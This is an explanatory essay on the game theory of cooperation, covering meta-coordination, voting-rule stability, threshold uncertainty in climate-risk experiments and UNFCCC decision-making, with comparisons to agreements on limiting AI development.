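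Torges is more hopeful about developers than about their systems because the developers know less about who would benefit. In the worked example, if neither side knew whether it would be first or second, Nash's rule would give each an average of 7.5 and equal gains would give each 6.7. Both would prefer Nash's rule, so they would no longer disagree. This argument is strongest for systems that nobody has built yet and weak for a cap on today's models, because everyone can see which companies are ahead.

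### Sharing emission cuts and freezing an AI lead

Fairness principles can require quite different things of the same country. In an invented example, industrialised countries as a group emit 50 units a year, developing countries emit another 50, and the two groups agree to cut the total from 100 to 50. The industrialised countries have 20% of the people and 60% of the income, and caused 70% of past emissions.

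| Principle | Cut by industrialised countries | Cut by developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per person | 40 | 10 |
| Cuts in proportion to past emissions | 35 | 15 |
| Cuts in proportion to income | 30 | 20 |

If the industrialised countries follow ability to pay and offer cuts of 30, while the developing countries follow population and offer 10, their offers fall 10 short of the goal. Both groups can still make the cuts they offered, but the disagreement might leave everyone with nothing if each group refused to cut anything until the other accepted its principle.

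Governments that agreed on a principle could still disagree about how to apply it. Counting past emissions from 1850 instead of 1990, for example, shifts more of the burden to countries that industrialised early. None of the principles mentions a particular country, but governments can work out their share of the burden under each one before they decide which is fair.

Limits on AI have a similar problem. The leader keeps its lead if every developer must stop where it is, but the others can catch up if all may advance to the same limit. The models described earlier differ on this point. Roussel and colleagues assume that a joint pause preserves the frontrunner's advantage, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader waits for its rival to catch up. Capability thresholds and flexible limits, the competing proposals of November 2026, could also affect leaders and followers differently.

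Suppose, as in the uneven concert game, that a freeze is worth 4 to the leader and 1 to the follower, a common limit is worth 2 to each, and a continued race is worth nothing to either. The leader can defend the freeze because it gives the larger total, and the follower can defend the common limit because it is more equal. If the leader could transfer 1.5 of its gain to the follower, the freeze would be worth 2.5 to each, and both would prefer it to the common limit.

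Whether such a payment would work depends on why the follower objects. Fearon distinguishes bargaining for a larger share from fear of what a partner will later do with its share. A follower that only wants better terms could accept the freeze in return for money or access to the leader's models. If the follower fears that the leader will later use its advantage to coerce it, compensation may not be enough, because the leader may be unable to promise credibly that it won't. This fear is probably weaker in climate negotiations, since a country that negotiates a smaller emission cut saves money but gains little power over the others.

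## Why is it hard to agree on a procedure for agreeing?

Choosing a procedure can be hard even for people with identical interests. Kuusisto and Rönnholm, building on earlier work with Valentin Goranko, study two-player games in which both win or both lose. In the simplest kind, the players choose from a set of identical boxes, round after round, until they both choose the same one and win. They can't talk, but they see each other's choices after every round. A protocol specifies what a player does after each possible history of choices. It can't pick out "the red box", because only the players' past choices distinguish one box from another.

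With four boxes, the first choice has to be random, so the players match a quarter of the time. If they miss, two good protocols are to keep choosing at random between the two boxes they just tried, or between the two neither tried, until they match. Each gives an even chance of matching in every later round, so the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that no protocol is faster. But if the players follow different protocols and miss in the first round, they will never match.

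Kuusisto and Rönnholm's meta-coordination problem is how players can settle on the same protocol when several are equally good. It arises in the four-box game, which has infinitely many equally good protocols. With two, three, or five or more boxes, only one protocol gives the shortest average time, so players who can work it out don't need to agree on which to use.

Players who both want the best protocol may disagree on what "best" means. With seven boxes, the protocol with the shortest average takes about 2.7 rounds but has no upper limit. Another averages 3 rounds but never takes more than four. If one player wants the best average and the other wants the best guarantee, a miss in the first round makes a miss in the second certain, because the player who wants the best average returns to the boxes they have already tried and the other avoids them.

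Researchers who train AI agents have met a similar difficulty. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) discusses a game with ten levers. Two agents each get a reward of 1 if they pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine arbitrarily, so agents from separate training runs match only about one time in nine and average 0.11. A training method called other-play makes agents choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that separately trained agents can both single out.

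Other-play earns 90% of the best payoff, about eight times what two mismatched agents earn. But it assumes that both developers will agree to use the same method. Treutlein and colleagues show that even this agreement isn't always enough, because other-play can have several equally good solutions that are incompatible with each other. They add a shared rule for breaking ties and prove that the result is optimal. They also concede that agreeing on arbitrary tie-breaks is the kind of advance arrangement that this research was meant to avoid.

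### Choosing how to choose

In both of these games, everyone wants the same result. Governments and companies usually also care which procedure they use because it affects the terms they get. If six governments want to settle a limit by a two-thirds vote, they first have to adopt the two-thirds rule. They might adopt it by consensus, but then they need a reason to require consensus.

The same question arises for constitutions. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) quotes the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who wrote in 1962 about rules for making constitutional decisions and asked, "How is the rule itself chosen?" Every procedure seems to need another procedure to select it, and so on without end.

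Groups do make decisions, so something must stop the regress. Actors can follow a procedure without fully justifying it, as long as they expect each other to follow it. Those expectations can have several sources.

A group can settle on a procedure by following precedent. If it decided by consensus last time, each member may expect the others to do so again. The philosopher David Lewis explained conventions, such as driving on a particular side of the road, in roughly this way. Precedent has kept the UN climate talks on consensus, although their members never adopted a general voting rule. AI negotiators have less precedent to follow. They could copy arms control, aviation safety or the climate talks, but these give very different roles to governments, companies and technical experts.

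Actors without a precedent may still find a focal point, an option that stands out and that each expects the others to notice too. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place, many chose Grand Central Station.

Focal points are less useful when there are several. Suppose two players are trying to choose the same box out of five and miss twice. The first player chooses A and then B, while the second chooses B and then C. B is now the only box both have tried, A the only one tried just in the first round, and C the only one tried just in the second. Each box stands out for a different reason, and the players would be sure to match if both used the same reason to choose. Kuusisto and Rönnholm note that the players may need a convention to decide between the three. If each player picks one of them at random,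 they match only a third of the time.

Competing interests make agreement even harder. Several principles for sharing emission cuts are simple enough to stand out, and each side can sincerely regard the one it favours as the obvious choice.

An existing authority can stop the regress by imposing a procedure. A national legislature could tell the AI companies in its territory how to agree on a limit, which would also remove their fear of breaking competition law. But American and Chinese companies answer to different governments, and no court or legislature can impose a procedure on both.

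Finally, one actor can move first by publicly committing to a procedure. The others then do best to join, provided they prefer any working procedure to none. But the first mover gets the procedure it prefers, so actors may rush to commit to procedures just as they may rush to commit to terms.

### Who pays for the institution?

If no authority exists, the actors may have to build one, and each may prefer that the others pay for it. Suppose six developers would all benefit from an independent inspectorate. Each unit of money contributed improves inspections by an amount worth 0.4 units to each of the six. If they all contribute one unit, each pays 1 and gets 2.4 in benefits. But a developer that keeps its unit saves 1 and loses only 0.4 in benefits. Each therefore does best to contribute nothing, and if they all do that, there is no inspectorate.

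So the developers need an institution to escape a prisoner's dilemma, but contributing to that institution is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem. The sociologist Pamela Oliver pointed out in 1980 that rewarding cooperators or punishing defectors benefits the whole group, so each member would like somebody else to do it. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Bates used the problem to criticize theories that explain institutions by their benefits. He argued that even if an institution would make everyone equally better off, each actor would prefer to enjoy it without helping to create it. If some would gain more than others, they would also disagree about which institution to create.

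Another sociologist, Douglas Heckathorn, treated cooperating and enforcing cooperation as separate decisions. A developer could pace its own work and leave the inspections to others. Or it could race while helping to enforce limits on its rivals, which Heckathorn called hypocritical cooperation. Such a developer is still useful to the group, because its support for enforcement makes racing less attractive to everyone else. A government does something similar when it pays for monitoring while breaking its own emissions target.

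The second problem is often easier than the first, because enforcing a limit can cost much less than obeying it. A long pause might cost a developer a large part of its future revenue, while its share of an inspectorate's budget would be small. One actor with a lot at stake may also be willing to fund enforcement alone. In the example, a developer that valued each unit of inspection at more than 1 would contribute regardless of what the others did. But enforcers may also lose a lot by punishing a large country or a leading company, because the target can retaliate.

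Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, took up Bates's puzzle in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In one of her cases, water users in southern California were pumping groundwater faster than it could refill. They built their rules gradually. They formed associations to exchange information, used the courts to establish who was pumping how much, and then negotiated limits. The early steps took fairly little effort and made the later ones easier. Her cases show that people can overcome the second-order problem, but these water users could rely on existing state courts and agencies. Governments that negotiate over climate or AI have much weaker institutions above them.

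### Why a rule can survive when most members dislike it

A group that has a procedure may later want to change it. Barberà and Jackson ask which voting rules would survive if a group used each rule to vote on its own replacement. In their model, a rule is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. A rule that needs *s* votes is self-stable if, for every alternative rule, fewer than *s* members prefer the alternative.

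Suppose six actors decide by unanimity. Five would prefer a four-vote rule, but the sixth wants to keep its veto. Changing the rule takes six votes and only five actors support it, so unanimity survives. If the group had started with the four-vote rule, that rule would also have survived, because only one member would have voted to replace it with unanimity. The same actors with the same preferences can therefore keep either rule, depending on which one they started with. A five-vote rule would be much less stable than unanimity, because the five could use it to adopt the four-vote rule.

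The European Union's draft constitution of 2003 would have let the heads of government replace unanimity with qualified majority voting in some areas, but only if they agreed unanimously. In California, by contrast, school bonds needed a two-thirds vote until 2000, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. They lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote. Barberà and Jackson call a two-thirds rule that half the voters can amend "inherently unstable".

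Their model also explains why members might want different rules. Members choose a rule before they know which proposals will come up, but each knows how likely it is to favour change. The rule a member prefers depends on how that likelihood compares with the other members'. If all members are equally likely to favour change and their number is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule. This holds even if they are all very unlikely to favour change, because each is still more likely to be on the larger side of a vote than the smaller one.

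In a divided group, a permissive voting rule may not last, because it also makes it easier to tighten the rule. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, which could describe ten governments, six members favour change 99% of the time and four favour it 1% of the time. Under a six-vote rule, the six would lower the requirement to four votes. But the four who usually oppose change could then raise it to eight, and the six wouldn't have enough votes to lower it again. Only rules that need seven or eight votes are self-stable.

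Some groups have no self-stable rule. In another example with five members, three would vote to replace a three-vote rule with a two-vote rule, and the other two would then vote to change it back. A group can avoid this by requiring more votes to amend its rules than to make ordinary decisions. In the model, simple majority for ordinary decisions is always stable if amendments need unanimity. The group can also use the amendment rule for changes to the amendment rule itself. This resolves the regress, at least formally, because the group doesn't need a third rule for changing the amendment rule, a fourth for changing the third, and so on.

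Barberà and Jackson don't claim that stable rules are better. A rule can last because it suits the group or because one member can block any improvement. In their model, every member also has an equal vote and no one can leave. In the example with six actors, the five could leave and start a new group with a four-vote rule, so the sixth's veto is weaker than it seems. But if the sixth is the largest emitter or the leading AI developer, a limit without it may achieve little, and the threat to leave is weak.

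### Agreeing on what the question is about

Even a group that has accepted majority voting can fail to reach a stable decision. Suppose three actors rank three policies on AI development as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor 1** | pause | slowdown | no limit |
| **Actor 2** | slowdown | no limit | pause |
| **Actor 3** | no limit | pause | slowdown |

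Suppose three actors vote on limits to AI development. A pause beats a slowdown by two votes to one, a slowdown beats no limit, and no limit beats a pause. This is a voting cycle, or Condorcet paradox. If the actors vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option left until last always wins. Each actor therefore wants its own favourite left until last, so their disagreement about policy becomes a disagreement about the order of the votes.

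List (2002), in *Two concepts of agreement*, describes two kinds of agreement that could resolve the problem. The actors could reach substantive agreement by coming to have the same preferences, or they could agree on what the question is about while still disagreeing on the answer. List calls the second kind "agreement at a meta-level", though it concerns the subject of the dispute, not the procedure for settling it.

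Suppose all three actors come to judge the options by strictness, with no limit at one end, a pause at the other and a slowdown between them. Each has a favourite point on the scale and likes options less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Actor 3 still wants no limit, but now ranks a slowdown second and a pause last. A slowdown then beats both alternatives by two votes to one, and the order of the votes no longer affects the result. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters whose preferences are single-peaked on the same scale, no option can beat the middle voter's favourite.

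The agreement can be partial. List cites studies in which majority voting was likely to give consistent results even when only 75% of voters, or fewer, had preferences that fitted a common scale.

List suggests that discussion could produce single-peaked preferences in three steps. People settle on one scale for judging the options, agree where each option lies on it, and then rank the options by distance from their favourite. He considers the first step the hardest because people may disagree about, for instance, whether economic growth or the environment should come first.

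Evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which researchers interview members of the public, bring them together for a weekend of discussion and then ask the same questions again. According to List, preferences moved closer to single-peakedness in every one of a set of Texas polls on energy, and were at least as close as before in an Australian poll on the future of the monarchy. In a fuller study, *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) found a similar movement that was more than a by-product of people coming to want the same things. In the published abstract, they also report that single-peakedness increased more on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

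This is encouraging, but the effect may be smaller for climate and AI because they are prominent issues. The people in these polls were also free to change their minds after a weekend's discussion, whereas diplomats follow instructions. List also mentions work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that deliberation could move separate groups of like-minded people further apart. Governments that develop their positions mainly with domestic advisers may run the same risk.

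Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that people may find it harder to agree on what a question is about than on the answer. To agree on what it is about, they have to attach the same meaning to the words they use and accept the same facts about each option. Two developers might agree that strictness is what matters and still dispute whether a cap on computing power is stricter than a set of tests. But people can support the same policy for different reasons. In Ottonelli and Porello's example, different kinds of feminists and liberals have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while meaning different things by it. Similarly, one government might accept a slowdown in AI to protect jobs and another to prevent a loss of control.

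They also object that this approach makes people who see the question differently look irrational. Actor 3's original ranking puts the two extremes above the compromise, which seems odd if strictness is all that matters. But it makes sense if actor 3 thinks that inspectors could verify a pause and not a slowdown. If the others insisted on considering only strictness, they would ignore a real problem with their compromise.

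The objection is stronger against List's explanation than against the hope of avoiding voting cycles. As List notes, preferences can be single-peaked even if people don't think about the issue in the same terms. Computer simulations in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and coherent aggregation* suggest that rational deliberation tends to bring preferences closer to a "single-plateaued" pattern, in which several neighbouring options can tie for first place. That pattern also allows consistent group decisions, but the paper argues that List's kind of agreement doesn't explain how it arises.

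All of this helps only groups that decide by majority. If a slowdown requires unanimous agreement and the default is no limit, actor 3 would block it even after accepting that the question is about strictness, because it still prefers no limit.

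## What changes when nobody knows where the danger begins?

A country that cheats on an ordinary emissions agreement still benefits from the others' efforts. But if catastrophe is certain once total effort falls below a known level, one country's cheating could cause a catastrophe that harms it too. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that a known threshold of this kind can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies can restore the prisoner's dilemma.

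### When everyone knows the threshold

Suppose ten actors each lose 50 if their total effort falls short of 150 units, and each actor also loses 1 for every unit it supplies. If the other nine supply 15 units each, the tenth will do the same, because it would rather lose 15 than 50. Everyone supplying 15 is therefore an equilibrium, and nobody has to police it. Everyone supplying nothing is also an equilibrium, because no actor would give up 150 to avoid losing 50.

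This is an assurance game with a fairly low threshold for cooperating. An actor should supply its 15 units if it is more than 30% sure that the other nine will supply theirs, whereas the developers in the opening table had to be two-thirds sure. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to supply its units for there to be a 30% chance that all of them do.

In Barrett's own model, which also includes gradual warming, countries can face a prisoner's dilemma even when they know the threshold. Each country gains *bQ* from the total cut in emissions *Q*, pays *cq*²/2 for its own cut *q*, and loses *X* if *Q* is below the threshold. With 20 countries, *b* and *c* at 1 and a threshold of 600, the countries as a group gain from avoiding the catastrophe if *X* is at least 50. But a country that cuts by 1 instead of its share of 30 saves about 420, so each will do its share voluntarily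 only if *X* is at least 421. They face the dilemma when *X* is between 50 and 421.

When *X* is large enough, Barrett thinks a treaty can easily bring countries to the better equilibrium. In his example, six players have €40 each. If they don't raise €120 between them, there is a 90% chance that they lose whatever they have left. A treaty asks each player to pay €20. If one refuses to join, the other five do best to commit to €84 in total, which leaves €36 for the outsider to pay. The outsider then keeps €4, when it would have kept €20 by joining.

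This works only if the treaty's members can commit first. If the outsider could commit first to paying nothing, the other five would do better to pay €24 each than to gamble. A known threshold reduces the temptation to cheat, but the parties can still disagree about who pays.

### When the threshold could be anywhere in a range

Now suppose the ten actors know only that the threshold is somewhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. The best plan for the group is for each actor to supply 20 units, because the total of 200 removes the risk. But within that range, each additional unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That unit costs the actor who supplies it 1 and reduces that actor's expected loss by only 0.5, although it reduces the group's by 5. Whatever the others do, each actor therefore does better by supplying nothing, so all ten supply nothing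 and lose 50 each.

The average threshold is still 150, and the catastrophe is as bad as before. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have the same effect as uncertainty about the threshold. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the loss could be anything from 20 to 80, an actor that judges by the average loss still prefers to contribute 15.

If the range is *w* units wide, a unit within it is worth 50/*w* to the actor who supplies it. Cooperation becomes possible again when *w* is below 50, for example if the threshold is between 130 and 170. A worse catastrophe would also make cooperation possible. Even with the original range, supplying 20 each would be an equilibrium if each actor stood to lose more than 100.

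In Barrett's model with 20 countries, uncertainty barely changes what the group should do but greatly changes what each country will do voluntarily.

| Threshold | Smallest *X* at which the group gains by removing the risk | Smallest *X* at which each country will do its share |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |

(Barrett gives 8,703 and 9,923 for the last two figures, but his payoff formula implies the lower ones. With a total of 610, for example, a country that cuts slightly less saves a net 29.5 per unit and raises the risk by a twentieth per unit. A loss of 590 is enough to deter it.)

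These ranges are also unusually favourable to cooperation, because they have a definite upper end that countries can aim for. Barrett shows that most probability distributions don't have one. He cites an estimate that the large polar ice sheets could tip at a carbon dioxide concentration anywhere from 350 to 550 parts per million. Countries could all agree that 350 was the prudent limit and still push the concentration past 550.

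### Groups that knew the target

The game with six players and €40 each comes from Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. In each of ten rounds, each player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without talking to the others. If the fund fell short of €120, players lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

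Only the 90% version gives players a clear financial reason to pay. Paying €2 in every round leaves a player with €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect €4 at 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Even at 90%, only half of the ten groups reached the target, so, as in the minimum-effort experiments, players could see which outcome was best and still fail to reach it.

Barrett attributes these failures mainly to the ban on communication. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested communication and inequality together in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, with 240 students at the University of Magdeburg and a 50% chance of loss. A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In some groups it charged everyone €2 a round, and in others it charged three players €4 a round and the other three nothing. When players in the unequal groups began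 choosing for themselves, the "rich" had €40 and the "poor" €28. In some groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they meant to contribute.

| Starting positions | Reached the target without pledges | Reached the target with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 groups | 7 of 10 groups |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 groups | 6 of 10 groups |

In the unequal groups, if everyone paid €2 in each remaining round, the rich would end with €26 and the poor with €14. The poor could expect the same €14 on average by paying nothing and gambling, so they had no financial reason to pay unless the rich paid more. In the first free round, rich players paid €3.17 on average in groups that succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more.

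The samples are small, so the drop from five successes to two could easily be chance, and even the rise from two to six is not statistically significant by the usual standard. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that communication improved results but did not sway committed free riders. Tavoni's successful groups corrected an unequal start, but *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) reports that the poor contributed disproportionately.

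### How precise does the warning have to be?

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested Barrett's theory with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group's total fell short of the threshold. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution.

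With a threshold of exactly 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it. But when only the threshold was uncertain, ranging from 100 to 200, nine of ten groups were certain to suffer the loss and the tenth had a 93% chance of suffering it. When both were uncertain, seven groups were certain to suffer the loss and the other three had at least an 80% chance.

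Players proposed at least as much when the threshold was uncertain as when it was known. Under uncertainty, they proposed an average total of 166 chips and pledged almost 16 each, but contributed fewer than 8 each. With a known threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. Much as in Charness's experiments, promises were reliable when keeping them was in the player's interest.

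In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five versions of the game to find out how narrow the range must be. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so it is worth buying if it lowers the buyer's expected loss by at least €0.95. That requires a range no wider than 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips.

| Threshold | Result in ten groups | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
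|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 were certain to avoid it; 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none had any chance | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none had any chance | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

The collapse came where the theory predicted, between a range of 10 chips and one of 20. At the wider ranges, where the theory predicts no contributions, players still contributed, often giving all their cheap chips. The groups in the first and last rows appear to be the same ones as in the 2012 experiment, so the two studies are only partly independent.

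Real negotiators would probably learn about a threshold gradually, after years of cooperating or failing to. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reproduced this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, using the ten-round game with six players, $40 each and a 90% loss for groups that fell short. In three of the four versions, the threshold could at first be anything from $0 to $240. In two of those, players received an unexpected warning in round six that narrowed the range.

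| What players knew | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| exactly $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of success rose from 42% to 61%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Hurlstone and colleagues think it would have been with a larger sample. The wider warning didn't improve the chance of success.

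Large uncertainty reduced cooperation less here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Groups that never received a warning contributed about $101, close to the $107 that would have been best for them jointly and far above the $11 expected from self-interested players. It may have helped that players could watch and respond to each other for ten rounds. It may also have helped that every dollar lowered the risk a little, whereas when Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, the first 100 chips did nothing to prevent the loss.

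Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may need to fall to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold value. These percentages are hard to apply to the climate. The researchers describe both 145–155 and 108–132 as a 10% uncertainty, though the first range extends about 3% either side of its midpoint and the second extends 10%. In the theory, the width that permits cooperation depends on the size of the loss relative to the cost of preventing it, rather than on a fixed percentage. Doubling the loss in Barrett and Dannenberg's game would therefore double the permissible range to about 32 chips.

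### From students to governments

The players in all these games risked only money the experimenters had given them. Barrett and Dannenberg included an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. Players also knew the size of the group, the cost of contributing and the odds of every threshold, and (except in the unequal games) had the same resources and faced the same loss. Governments differ from the players in all of these respects, and climate damage will be much worse for some of them than for others. Tavoni and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to climate policy.

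Governments could do better or worse than students. They can negotiate for years, write treaties and punish each other through trade, but they also act for other people. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had elected representatives play the game for their groups and found that people choose representatives who enforce cooperation through extortion. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the location of a threshold matters than of how precisely governments would need to know it.

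The players also never doubted that there was a threshold. In the example with ten actors and a threshold of 150, suppose one actor thinks there is only a 20% chance that any catastrophe will follow. Its expected loss is 10, so it won't pay 15. The other nine can still reach the threshold by paying 16.7 each. But an actor that fully believes in the danger could then save 15 by pretending to doubt it, and the rest couldn't easily tell whether its doubt was honest. If eight claimed to be sceptics, the other two would have to pay 75 each to avoid losing 50, so they would pay nothing.

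Some actors may instead think that the danger rises smoothly. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, show that the shape of this risk curve strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible. So actors who agree the danger is serious can still disagree about which game they are playing. A threshold that everyone believes in seems to help cooperation even if nobody knows where it is. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, Barrett and Dannenberg found in another experiment that people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

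Actors might also have no idea what odds to assign. If the ten actors planned for the worst possible threshold, 200, paying 20 each would be an equilibrium again. But an actor that also assumed the worst about the other nine would pay nothing. *Uncertainty and International Climate Change Negotiations* models governments that choose the policy with the best worst-case result, and explains their failure to coordinate as an equilibrium of that game. The students weren't especially cautious. After the narrower warning, an average of $22 per player would have removed all risk, but only two of Hurlstone's ten groups contributed that much.

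### Would better measurement help?

Better measurement helps only if it narrows the range enough. In the example with ten actors, narrowing the range from 100 units to 60 would leave all ten supplying nothing, but narrowing it to 40 could bring them to full cooperation. Funders who stopped the research at 60 might wrongly conclude that negotiators ignore science.

Barrett is pessimistic about reaching that point. He told Climate Central that uncertainty about the threshold would have to fall almost to zero, and that it never can. His later work with Dannenberg implies a less strict requirement, but early warnings have other problems. A system may recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point, and researchers hope to detect this slowing. The method can miss real thresholds and signal false ones. It also works only close to the threshold, when stopping in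 time has become much more expensive or impossible.

Hoping for a warning might itself affect what people do now. The players in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment didn't know that one was coming. If they had, they might have prepared for it or waited and hoped for good news. No experiment described here tests this.

Actors who know the threshold also have no reason to exceed it. In the example, nobody gains by supplying the 151st unit, and the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment that knew the threshold was 150 contributed an average of 151 chips. This is efficient if the estimate is right, but if the true threshold is 160, each of the ten actors pays 15 and still loses 50. Hurlstone's groups knowingly took a similar risk by proposing about $120 when the threshold was equally likely to be above or below that.

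Barrett suggests his theory could also apply to space debris, antibiotic resistance and overfishing, but he doesn't discuss AI. The closest comparison is Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which AI firms can safely race up to the threshold because they know where it is. If both firms overestimated how far they could safely go, they would reach dangerous capabilities at full speed while keeping to their agreement.

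Barrett advises climate negotiators to look for ways of cutting emissions that don't depend on knowing a threshold. He jokes that a doomsday machine, programmed to cause a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases, would solve the problem. Countries can get some of the same effect by agreeing on penalties, such as trade restrictions, that outweigh the gain from cheating.

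## What does the record of climate diplomacy show?

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992, and its members have met almost every year since 1995 as the Conference of the Parties, or COP. Before they could agree on emissions, they had to settle how to make decisions, who would set each country's target and what to do when some members refused to go along.

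### The voting rule that nobody adopted

The convention required its members to adopt rules of procedure by consensus at their first meeting, in Berlin. A country that feared losing votes could therefore stop the others from adopting a voting rule.

The draft in UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) puts square brackets, the negotiators' sign for text they haven't agreed, around the whole of Rule 42, on voting. It offers two versions of the main clause:

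- Alternative A asks members to seek consensus and, as a last resort, to decide by two-thirds of those voting. Further brackets leave open whether a new protocol would need consensus or three-quarters, and whether some decisions about money would need consensus.
- Alternative B requires consensus on everything of substance except financial matters, which two-thirds could decide.

Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait insisted on consensus for new protocols, while donor countries wanted it for decisions about money. Alternative B would have kept the exporters' veto and removed the donors'. The brackets also enclose the clauses that let a simple majority settle procedural questions and let the president rule on what counts as procedural, so members had no agreed way to decide either matter.

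Chen Chimutengwende, the Zimbabwean president of the second conference, tried to find a compromise on voting rules. *Note by Mr. Chen Chimutengwende (Zimbabwe), President of the Conference* (Chimutengwende, 1997) lists eight positions, ranging from consensus on every decision to a two-thirds majority on every decision. Some members wanted separate majorities among industrialised countries and among other countries. Chimutengwende suggested a majority of either three-quarters or seven-eighths for all decisions of substance. If all 171 members voted, 44 could block a proposal under the first rule and 22 under the second. He hoped the seven-eighths rule would reassure countries that feared the others would ignore their concerns, but members adopted neither rule.

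Every conference since Berlin has applied the draft rules without Rule 42, the voting rule. Consensus is self-stable in Barberà and Jackson's sense, because any member who prefers it can block a change. Members could get around this by amending the convention, which takes a three-quarters vote. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment to add a voting rule, but the other members never agreed to it. The amendment would also have bound only the countries that ratified it, so members at the same conference could have been subject to different rules.

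### How chairs override objections

Chimutengwende concluded that "consensus does not mean unanimity", which leaves the chair to judge how much opposition is too much. Chairs had already used this freedom in Berlin. Four countries had offered to host the convention's secretariat, and the committee chair, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, proposed an "informal survey" by secret ballot, which he said wasn't a vote. Canada, one of the four, replied that it was still a majority decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995). The survey went ahead, and Bonn won in the third round. Estrada-Oyuela also closed a debate on technology transfer while the United States was still protesting.

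The same conference adopted the Berlin Mandate, which opened the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol. The decision stood, although UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its First Session* (1995) records that Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela entered formal reservations on it.

Later presidents differed in how willing they were to override objections. At Copenhagen in 2009, a few countries, including Venezuela, Bolivia and Sudan, objected to an accord that a small group of leaders had negotiated, and the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican president declared a similar package adopted although Bolivia objected. In Doha in 2012, the Qatari president likewise overrode objections from Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. The following June, those three countries refused to accept the agenda of one of the convention's standing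 bodies, which lost its whole two-week session as a result. In Baku in 2024, the president declared a new finance goal adopted before India could object.

Whether a member can block a decision under consensus depends partly on how many allies it has and how much trouble it can cause later. This flexibility has saved several decisions from being blocked, but it also means a country can't be sure in advance whether its objection will count.

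### From negotiated targets to national pledges

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries negotiated binding targets that averaged about 5% below their 1990 emissions. Developing countries had no targets. The protocol could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced about 36%, declined to ratify. Russia had produced about 17% and the remaining countries only 47%, so the American refusal gave Russia the power to block the treaty. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed terms for its entry to the World Trade Organization.

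The Kyoto Protocol kept losing participants. Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia took no targets for the second commitment period, which covered well under a fifth of world emissions.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the attempt to negotiate each country's share of emissions cuts. Each government sets its own target, reports on progress and submits a new target every five years, but has no legal duty to meet its targets. Almost every country joined, and the agreement took effect in less than a year. President Obama could bring in the United States without asking the Senate, which would almost certainly have refused.

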